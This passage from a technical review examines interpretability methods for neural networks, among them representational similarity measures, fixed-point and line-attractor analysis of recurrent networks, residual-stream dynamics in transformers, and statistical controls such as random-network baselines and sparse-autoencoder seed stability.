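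Another remedy is to let each feature's weight vary. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reweighted the features of nine vision networks, with between 8 and 201 layers, to fit brain scans as well as possible before applying RSA. Reweighting can make a property that a network represents weakly count for more in the comparison. But it also makes it easier for different models to fit the same data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for any one of them. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested a flexible comparison by generating artificial behavioural data from each of several models and checking whether the comparison could identify the source. The comparison's accuracy stayed below 80%, even with millions of judgements about triplets of items.

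Some defenders reply on more philosophical grounds that "representation is the representation of similarities", so two systems with the same distances represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the score still changes with the choice of images, and that this definition leaves out what researchers usually want to know, such as whether a system recognises objects by shape or by gloss. They still recommend RSA for comparing a system's distances with those predicted by an explicit hypothesis, such as that the system responds to brightness, instead of with those of another system that nobody understands. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) likewise presents RSA as an exploratory tool that can guide the development of more specific models.

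RSA and CKA can show whether two systems separate a particular set of inputs in similar ways, which is useful for matching layers or tracking how a network changes during training. They can't show that the systems use the same features or carry out the same steps, and a low score doesn't rule out that the systems compute the same function.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better measure alone would solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance would give too much weight to activity that has no effect on the output. Interventions don't fully solve it either, because researchers usually use PCA or a similar method to choose what to intervene on. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what the system does. With the two-feature network, a researcher could remove the easy feature and see that the network still answers correctly about the hard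 one, which would show that the network computes something besides the easy feature.

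## Can the methods used for neural dynamics explain recurrent networks and transformers?

RSA and CKA compare snapshots of activity but don't measure how one state leads to the next. A recurrent network computes through this succession of states. Neuroscientists who study how the brain prepares a movement or holds a memory often treat a population of neurons as a dynamical system, meaning that its current state and input determine its next state. They have to infer the rule that determines the next state from recordings, whereas researchers can analyse an artificial network's rule directly.

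### States that barely change

For a recurrent network with state h and input x, the rule is

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

With hundreds of units, F is too complicated to understand everywhere at once. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed concentrating on fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. To find them, a researcher holds the input constant and searches for states that minimise

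q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

This quantity is zero only at a fixed point. Minimizing it can find both stable fixed points, called attractors, and saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it in a few. Running the network until it settles would be simpler, but would find only attractors. Saddles often matter because a small push to one side or the other decides which attractor the network ends up in. Minimizing the quantity also finds slow points, where the state drifts too slowly to matter during the task.

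Close to a fixed point, the update is approximately linear. If Δh is a small displacement from it, then

Δh(t) ≈ J Δh(t−1), where Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ

An eigenvector of J is a pattern of activity that this update only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ. Over k steps, the update multiplies the pattern by λᵏ. The time constant, τ = |1/ln|λ||, is the number of steps a decaying pattern takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

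| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 steps | Practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 steps | 90% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% |

An eigenvalue of 0.99 therefore gives a memory of about 100 steps. If an eigenvalue is above 1, the pattern grows and the fixed point is unstable. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a rotation.

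Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero, with occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the value of the last pulse. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three remembered values. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

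To test whether the network uses a saddle to switch between memories, they varied the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's path came closer to the saddle, until the network switched to the other memory. The test is convincing for the one transition they examined.

They also trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. Each oscillation had a fixed point in its middle, and the complex eigenvalues of the linear approximation around that point closely predicted the frequency. This was less certain to work, because the network oscillates far from the fixed point, and the approximation might have failed at that distance.

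### A line of fixed points

Separate attractors can store a few distinct values, but storing a running total requires a continuous range of values. A line attractor provides this range because every point along the line is a fixed point, and the network's state returns to the line from either side.

A network with two units can add up positive and negative words. At each step, unit 1 keeps its value and adds half of unit 2's, while unit 2's value halves. Any state in which unit 2 is zero is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line. If the network starts at (0, 0) and a positive word adds 1 to unit 2, the state goes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0). A negative word that subtracts 1 from unit 2 would then move the state back toward (0, 0).

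An input of (1, −1) strongly affects both units, but the effect fades to zero. The network retains only the sum of an input's effects on the two units, and it stores that sum in unit 1 alone. The left eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, here (1, 1), determines how much of an input lasts, and the corresponding right eigenvector, here (1, 0), is the direction in which the network stores it. Recording how strongly each unit responds to a word would not reveal either eigenvector.

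### How recurrent networks judge a review

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for this mechanism in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on three data sets. Their main example is an LSTM, whose gates control what it keeps and forgets, trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in its states. A line attractor makes four predictions, and they tested each one:

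| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed points form a line that determines the output | Find about 500 fixed points by minimising q | They lay along a curve that pointed in the same direction as the output weights |
| Without input, the state moves to the line and stays there | Start from random visited states, and calculate eigenvalues | Movement almost stopped within a few steps, and the slowest pattern lasted about 1,000 tokens |
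| Positive and negative words push in opposite directions | Calculate the linear effect of 100 words of each kind | They did, and neutral words had little effect |
| The pushes add up along the line | Compare the line with the right eigenvector of the slowest pattern | They matched far better than random directions did |

The next two patterns lasted about 100 tokens. The average review has about 175 words, so only a few patterns can carry information from beginning to end.

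This analysis calculates influences from the network's update rule, so an unrecorded common driver can't explain the result, as it could with Granger causality. The mechanism appeared, with small variations, in almost every combination of network and data set. When trained on Yelp, the simplest type of network also had an unstable oscillation.

The linear approximation is good over short periods. Its error in predicting the LSTM's next state was around 10%, but errors accumulated over a whole review, and an LSTM that used only the approximation classified reviews much worse than the full LSTM.

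Adding up positive and negative words also ignores their order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". How much this matters depends on the data. On Yelp reviews, the three types of gated network scored between 95.1% and 95.8%, and a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4%. On IMDB film reviews, the same classifier scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks. Summing evidence may therefore account for almost all of the networks' accuracy on IMDB, while on Yelp about two percentage points probably depend on something else.

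Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not report moving the network's state along the line partway through a review. Resetting its position on the line to the neutral point, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, should erase the sentiment accumulated so far without impairing how the network processes the remaining words.

A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined words that modify other words. In its artificial task, "extremely" strengthened only the next word, while "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with other activity patterns that decayed after a modifier. The network could therefore keep a temporary record of the modifier alongside its lasting total of the evidence. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that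 sort texts into N classes typically keep their evidence in N − 1 dimensions, so with three classes the line becomes a triangle.

### Different geometry, similar dynamics

Two networks could have differently spaced fixed points and still move between them in the same way. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested this on three neuroscience tasks. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random starts.

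They first compared the networks with SVCCA, a similarity measure based on matching directions in two sets of activity. Although all the networks had learned the task, they clustered by architecture and activation function. CKA, another similarity measure, confirmed this main pattern. Sometimes a trained and an untrained network even scored as more similar than two trained networks with different activation functions.

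For the task with three remembered values, they reduced each network to a graph with the fixed points as nodes. To draw the links, they started the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went. These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. In the sine-wave task, every architecture used one fixed point per frequency, with a pair of eigenvalues that matched the oscillation. The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All the architectures used approximate line attractors for this, but the graphs clustered by activation function, and networks with gates spread the total over more patterns.

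Some of this agreement follows from the tasks. A network that has to hold any of eight combinations indefinitely needs eight stable states, whatever its architecture. The saddles are more informative. If a network stored the three values independently, each value would have two stable states and an unstable one between them, which gives 3³ = 27 fixed points. They would form a cube with attractors at the 8 corners and unstable points on the 12 edges, on the 6 faces and in the centre. Sussillo and Barak's network, trained in a different way, had 16 saddles with one unstable direction instead of 12, and none with two or three. So the networks in the two studies have the same eight stable states, but different saddles mediate the transitions between them.

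The comparison also required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded any that didn't have the most common number. The discarded networks were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were also the most likely to have worked differently from the rest.

### What changes in a transformer

Each layer of a transformer changes the residual stream with its own attention and MLP steps, as the equations in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) show, so the model has no single update that it applies repeatedly. A vector that layer 5 leaves unchanged is a fixed point of layer 5, but layer 6 may change it a lot, and the model never returns to layer 5 for the same token. Attention also depends on the earlier tokens, so a different text can move the fixed point.

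Eigenvalues also lose their usual meaning when layers differ, because λᵏ describes k applications of the same map. Suppose one layer maps (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) and the next maps (x, y) to (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). Both layers have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so repeating either one would eventually shrink any disturbance toward zero. But applying the first and then the second makes the disturbance (0, 1) grow to (2, 0.5) and then (1, 4.25).

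Token positions offer another time axis, and the weights stay the same from one token to the next. But attention can use every earlier position, so the information that determines the next step grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network's memory has to fit in a state of fixed size, which is why a few slow patterns can explain so much about the network.

### Following the residual stream through the layers

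Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, nevertheless treated the residual stream as a state that changes from layer to layer. They recorded all 4,096 of its entries in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each of 1,000 short texts. They did this before each attention and MLP step, which gave 64 points in time per text.

The value of each residual stream entry at one point correlated strongly with its value at the next, at over 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Steps were larger in later layers, and largest in the last third of the model. Fernando and Guitchounts find the strong correlations surprising because nothing in the residual stream's design favours individual entries over other directions, but the correlations mainly show that single steps are fairly small. Each layer adds to what is already there, and even if the added part is unrelated to the existing one, the correlation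 stays above 0.8 as long as the added part's variance is less than 56% of the existing variance.

The paper also plots each entry's value against its change from layer to layer. The curves made an average of 10.74 turns, compared with about zero after the layers were shuffled, and the paper likens them to unstable periodic orbits. However, a signal that rises and falls tends to circle in such a plot, because the point moves right while the change is positive and left while it is negative. Shuffling the layers also removes this smooth rise and fall, so the difference in turns doesn't show that the model computes by rotating anything.

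Fernando and Guitchounts also ran a more informative perturbation experiment. They found the two principal components of the stream's path and laid a grid of points over the plane they define. While the model processed a standard sentence, they replaced the stream at a chosen layer with one of these points and followed it through the next 12 steps. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to return towards its normal path. After replacements at layer 0, it often ended far away. Recovery was even poorer at layer 31, but that is the last layer, so the stream had almost no time to recover. The abstract places this attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", but the recoveries described in the paper followed replacements in the middle of the model.

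The stream could return to its path even if the layers do not form an attractor. If the earlier tokens were left intact, attention could have copied the missing information back from them. Replacing the stream at every position would rule this out. The replacement vectors also contained only two components, so they lacked almost everything that distinguishes one text from another. Fernando and Guitchounts followed the stream's path but did not report whether the model's predictions recovered. They acknowledge that such large jumps may be unrealistic, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other texts.

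### Separating the predictable from the new

An alternative is to keep tokens as the time axis and change the decomposition. An SAE processes each token separately, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that its training objective amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent. Language model activations violate this assumption. The 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as the text went on.

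Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a new part, an idea they take from neuroscience:

x(t) ≈ D z_pred(t) + D z_new(t)

Both parts use the same learned directions D. An attention layer builds z_pred from the features of earlier tokens, and an SAE finds a few active features, z_new, in the remainder. Only z_new has to be sparse. The attention layer can use any earlier token, whereas seqNMF looks for a pattern that recurs with fixed delays.

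The term "predictable" is slightly misleading. The attention layer uses the current activation to select which earlier tokens to draw on, so the predictable part is what the layer can reconstruct from the past when it already has the present. Its size therefore doesn't measure how well the past predicts the present in Granger's sense.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens. It reconstructed the activations about as well as the best SAEs. The predictable part made up between 74% and 81% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. They attribute this to slow-moving context, although a constant offset shared by all tokens would also be large and perfectly predictable, and would explain none of the variance.

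To check whether the split separates slow from fast changes, they divided the activations into a slow half and a fast half and compared each with the features, using CKA:

| Features | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

They also used 50 stories that GPT-5 had written with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens came from the same event. With SAEs, similarity was generally low, and tokens tended to group by word, so that every "and" in a story ended up together. The new method is therefore more useful for finding where a topic or scene changes.

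The evidence on grammar is weaker. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "man" for a noun, then have to reread it as a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the subject and the verb was almost the same in both versions for the predictable part, but varied widely for SAE features. They take this stability as a sign that the predictable part reflects the correct reading. But any slowly changing code would give neighbouring words similar values in both versions, whether or not it encoded the grammar. A better test would alter the predictable part at "man" and check whether the model then expects a different continuation.

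Lubana and colleagues did run one intervention, on a task in which the model has to learn a graph from context. The text was a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". After enough steps, the model tended to predict neighbours of the current word. The researchers then replaced the last token's position on a two-dimensional map of the features with that of another node. With the predictable part of the features, this edit shifted the model's predictions to the new node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes. The edit did not work with any other type of feature. This is an advantage for the predictable part, but the edit still failed for most nodes, and the researchers leave systematic interventions to future work.

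How well the method works also depends on the layer. At layer 26 of a Llama model, about four-fifths of the way through, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context they don't need to predict the next token. If so, an ordinary SAE may suit those layers better.

### Looking for recurring chunks

In psychology, chunking means grouping recurring sequences into units, as people do when they group letters into words. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a trained network's activity should contain recurring chunks that reflect the regularities in its training data, and offers three methods for finding these chunks.

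For small networks, they sort each unit's activations into a few levels and write each network state as a string of these levels. They then repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring strings into longer ones, much as a tokenizer builds words from letters. This produces a dictionary of state sequences.

For larger networks, they average the activity across all occurrences of a known word. A unit belongs to the word's chunk if its activation stays within a set tolerance of its average at every occurrence. A new state counts as an example of the chunk if it is close enough to the average across those units. For text without labels, they learn a list of typical activation vectors and match each token to the most similar one, which is close to k-means clustering. Only the first method finds sequences, since the other two treat each token separately. An earlier version of the work, *Discovering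 Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), lists finding multi-token chunks without supervision as future work.

The clearest causal test used a small recurrent network trained to predict the next letter in sequences containing ABCD. When the researchers replaced its state with the one that normally follows A, B or C and supplied the next letter of the sequence, its prediction changed as expected. In another experiment, a network already trained on ABCD and JKLMN was trained on the new word ABCDLMN. After each D, the researchers inserted the state that normally precedes L, and this network predicted the new sequence more accurately than an unaltered copy. But the inserted state already encodes L as the next letter, so some of the improvement comes directly from the insertion rather than from learning. Removing the insertions after training would show whether the network had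 learned the word any faster.

In LLaMA-3-8B, the averaged patterns detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" with few errors, and did so better than the most active features of an existing SAE. Detecting the current word is fairly easy, since its embedding enters the residual stream at the start. A harder test used stories with a fixed plot, in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. Wu and colleagues extracted a pattern at the ends of sentences from 20 such stories and 13 others. This pattern also distinguished the two kinds in 33 new stories.

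They then set the units in a word's chunk to their average values for that word, and the model wrote about cheese or cake. Setting the same units to zero could make it avoid the word, even after a prompt designed to elicit it. The main text gives examples of these effects but no success rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable they are. The rule for choosing units can also select units that have the same activation for every word, because they too stay close to their average for "cheese". Setting such units to zero could disturb the model in ways that have nothing to do with cheese. Wu and colleagues could check for this by setting the cheese units to zero and testing whether the model still writes normally about other subjects.

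## Which statistical controls keep these methods from finding structure that is not there?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis of the scans found voxels whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. Because the fish was dead, these results were false positives. The analysis had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

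### False positives among thousands of units

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 10,000 units responds more to one kind of text than to another. If none of them does, a test at the 5% level will still give a false positive for about 5% of them, or 500 units. If 100 units do and the test detects them all, the other 9,900 will still produce about 495 false positives, so about 83% of the units detected will be false positives.

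The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each unit then has to reach p < 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but misses many weak effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (rank / 10,000), and accepts the unit it belongs to and all those before it. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted units are false positives on average. In the example, the list would contain about 105 units, five of them false positives.

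Units in a network often respond alike, so their tests are not independent. A researcher can account for this by shuffling the texts' labels many times and recording the largest difference in any unit each time. A unit passes if its real difference is larger than 95% of these maxima. Unreported tests also count, so trying an analysis on 32 layers and reporting only the best one multiplies the number of tests by 32.

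### Choosing units and measuring them on the same data

Circular analysis means using the same data to select units and to measure how strongly they respond. Suppose the activations of 10,000 units vary from text to text but have nothing to do with whether the text is a sentence or a list of non-words. A researcher records 50 texts of each kind and picks the 100 units that respond most strongly to sentences compared with non-words. In these recordings, the chosen units' average response will be about half a standard deviation higher for sentences, but on new texts the difference will be about zero. Circular analysis also exaggerates real effects, because a unit is more likely to be selected when noise increases its measured effect. In 2009, Vul and colleagues traced implausibly high correlations between brain activity and behaviour to analyses of this kind.

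The solution is to select units on one part of the data and measure them on another, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did when they tested their language units on new stimuli. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) applies the same idea to components from 32 runs with different random seeds, using half of the objects to find each component's closest match in the other runs and the other half to measure how well the matched components agreed. With language models, the two parts should come from different documents, because tokens from the same document share a topic and much of their context.

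Held-out data of the same kind still can't show how far a result generalises. When Munigety reworded the prompts about who gave a drink to whom, the most important attention head carried the right name almost as well as before. But the features that responded to particular names had much weaker effects on the output, even when they responded as before.

### The analyst's choices

In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups had reached different results when studying the same question with the same brain-imaging dataset. Lindsay cites their study when she warns that complex systems are "easy to find stories in". Someone who analyses a trained network has similar freedom, since they choose the layer, the number of components, the threshold and the similarity measure. They can repeat the analysis with several reasonable choices and report every result, or fix the choices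 in advance.

Fixing a hypothesis in advance helps only if the results could contradict it. Munigety predicted that patching would recover a circuit already known in GPT-2, and this prediction could have failed. Another of Munigety's hypotheses was that the name features would be necessary for the answer, contribute to it, or merely correlate with it, which almost any result would have fitted.

### Plausible results from random networks

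*The Dead Salmons* describes a version of the fish experiment for artificial networks. Researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several principal components correlated with whether a review was positive, though the researchers don't expect these correlations to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A linear probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. Correction wouldn't remove this result, because the activations of a random network still carry some information about the input words, and a word like "awful" indicates the sentiment. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had computed the sentiment.

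The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and n the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a modest number of copies can give a significant result. The researchers used 100 copies for each of three tasks:

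| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Layers that did significantly better than the randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | The middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers |

Every BERT layer predicted sentiment far better than chance. In the location test, the control copies of the model kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, so only the variance explained beyond that can be attributed to training in the later layers.

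*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar control on SAEs, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens had activated a feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

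A likely reason is that a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and a random network keeps different words apart. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in randomised models responded to only one or a few. The SAEs had therefore picked up something that training added, but the score didn't reflect it. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The newer title identifies the scores as the problem, which fits the evidence better.

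Other results are also reasons not to dismiss SAEs entirely. In earlier work, the same kind of score clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models among their smaller models. SAEs also recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

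Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and did about as well at editing facts in the model. But the SAE can still learn a good deal under this restriction. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts almost perpendicular to any given feature, and it can turn within the permitted range until its cosine similarity with that feature is about 0.6.

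Completely fixed directions are a stricter baseline. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE, and scored about 0.6 for editing facts, compared with about 0.73. But on a third test, which picks the one feature that best predicts a concept such as sentiment, both kinds of SAE scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Voxels in the salmon scan appeared active for the same reason.

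### A null model for each method

A null model is a version of the data or network that lacks the structure in question but is otherwise as similar as possible. Different methods need different ones:

| Method | Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | Shuffle each unit's activations across inputs, separately for every unit | How often and how strongly each unit responds | Which units are active together |
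| ICA | Gaussian data with the same correlations | The correlations | The non-Gaussian shape that ICA relies on |
| Granger causality | Shift one signal by a long random interval | Each signal's own rhythm | The timing between the signals |
| Ablation | Remove equally many random units with similar activity, from the same layers | The size of the disturbance | The reason for choosing these units |
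| Any analysis of activations | Randomise the network's weights | The architecture and the inputs | What the network learned |

For NMF, suppose two units have the activations (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) for four inputs. One part reproduces both rows exactly. Shuffling might change the second row to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the best single part then leaves 14% of the total squared activation unexplained. If NMF fits shuffled tables almost as well as the real one, the units share few patterns. Real networks will usually pass this test, because even random weights make some units respond to the same words. Comparing the real network with a randomised one is therefore a stricter test.

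The same shuffling would be a poor null model for ICA. It makes the units independent, so ICA could return the individual units as its components and appear to have succeeded. A better null model is Gaussian data with the original correlations, because it has no structure beyond those correlations for ICA to find.

For Granger causality, shuffling individual time points would destroy each signal's rhythm as well as the link between the signals, so the threshold could be too low. Shifting a whole signal avoids this problem but doesn't protect against a hidden common driver. In the earlier example with hidden source z, a shift would also break the link between x and z, so the false influence would look highly significant. Shifting also works badly for regular rhythms like those in the crab's stomach, because the shifted signal can line up with the other almost as well as before.

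An ablation study needs many random sets of units as controls. If removing the chosen units does more damage than removing any of 20 random sets, the formula above gives p ≈ 0.048. A randomised network is of little use here because it has no abilities that ablation could impair.

How a network is randomised also matters. Heap and colleagues found that new random weights with the same average size as Pythia's trained weights gave activations more like the trained model's than Pythia's original starting weights did. *The Dead Salmons* lists milder options, such as randomising one block of layers or rotating the activations at random. Rotation suits claims about single units because it keeps all the information but mixes the units together. If the rotated axes are just as selective as the original units, the selectivity is not special to those units.

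### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons* calls comparison with random networks "a low bar". It also raises a deeper problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability: the data often can't single out one explanation. Suppose units A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit does. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the network's output. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple, and neither does testing more inputs. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the circuit with only B, since A has no effect in it. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A.

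The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which explanations they considered and which questions an explanation has to answer, and that they report all the explanations that fit equally well. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This exemption seems right for much of the work with NMF and ICA, as long as nobody presents the components as established mechanisms.

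### Do the same features come back?

Repeating a decomposition with another random seed directly tests whether it has one solution or many. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same text in the same order. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2.

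| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Average share that reappears in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% |

Both studies required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but Paulo and Belrose applied this threshold to the encoder as well as the decoder. They found that agreement between SAEs decreased with SAE size and increased with longer training. With nine seeds, about 35% of Pythia's features still appeared in only one SAE, and some of these had clear descriptions. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that appear in others.

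Gerasimov and colleagues report more reassuring results. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and masking the unstable ones barely affected how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. This held even when the researchers masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable features' lower frequency. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation. Each run's unstable features together covered a similar region of the activation space, which suggests that the runs divided the same region differently. However, these regions took up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and even unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably.

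Agreement also depends on how much data the SAEs were trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), SAEs with different seeds shared about 20% of their features at a stricter threshold of 0.9 after training on 200 million activations. After many passes over just 12,288 activations, they shared less than 0.01%. Shafran and colleagues trained their small SAEs on only 200 sentences, which is probably closer to the second case.

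SAEs trained from the same starting point can agree for reasons that have little to do with the network. If two runs begin with the same directions, their features may match at the end because they never moved far apart. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) makes this criticism of *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which ties an SAE's features to examples in the data to make them more stable. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed.

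The evidence for ICA is encouraging but mostly concerns embeddings. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that a large proportion of components from one run correlated strongly with exactly one component from another run. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024), ICA found more than 100 components with a common meaning across five models, while PCA found no such set. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) uses Icasso, which repeats ICA many times, clusters the components from all the runs and gives each cluster a reliability score from 0 to 1. Icasso could also test how stable ChatGLM3's templates are.

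There seem to be no comparable figures for NMF or semi-NMF on trained networks. Even good agreement between runs wouldn't show that the components reflect anything the network learned, since a random network could also yield the same components every time.

### Tests with a known answer

Null models and repeated runs can expose false structure, but measuring how much real structure a method misses requires a known answer, as the microprocessor provided. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity:

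| Type of SAE | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance in the first setting, and all four explained 71% in the second. TopK's near-perfect score in the first setting shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the failures there came from the other SAEs rather than the data. In the second setting, the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 inputs, and the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. Earlier tests gave more favourable results, but they typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. The simulated features were also independent of one another, unlike features in real text.

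A known circuit in a real model can also serve as a test. Munigety's patching experiment identified the same attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had found for the task with names. But those researchers had also used patching, so the agreement shows that the result is repeatable, though it is weaker evidence that the method finds the right mechanism. A stricter test would use a network whose mechanism people had designed, such as a transformer with a short algorithm written into its weights. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's logic-gate circuits, on which transfer entropy did poorly, come close to this. Nobody appears to have published such a test of NMF or ICA on a transformer.
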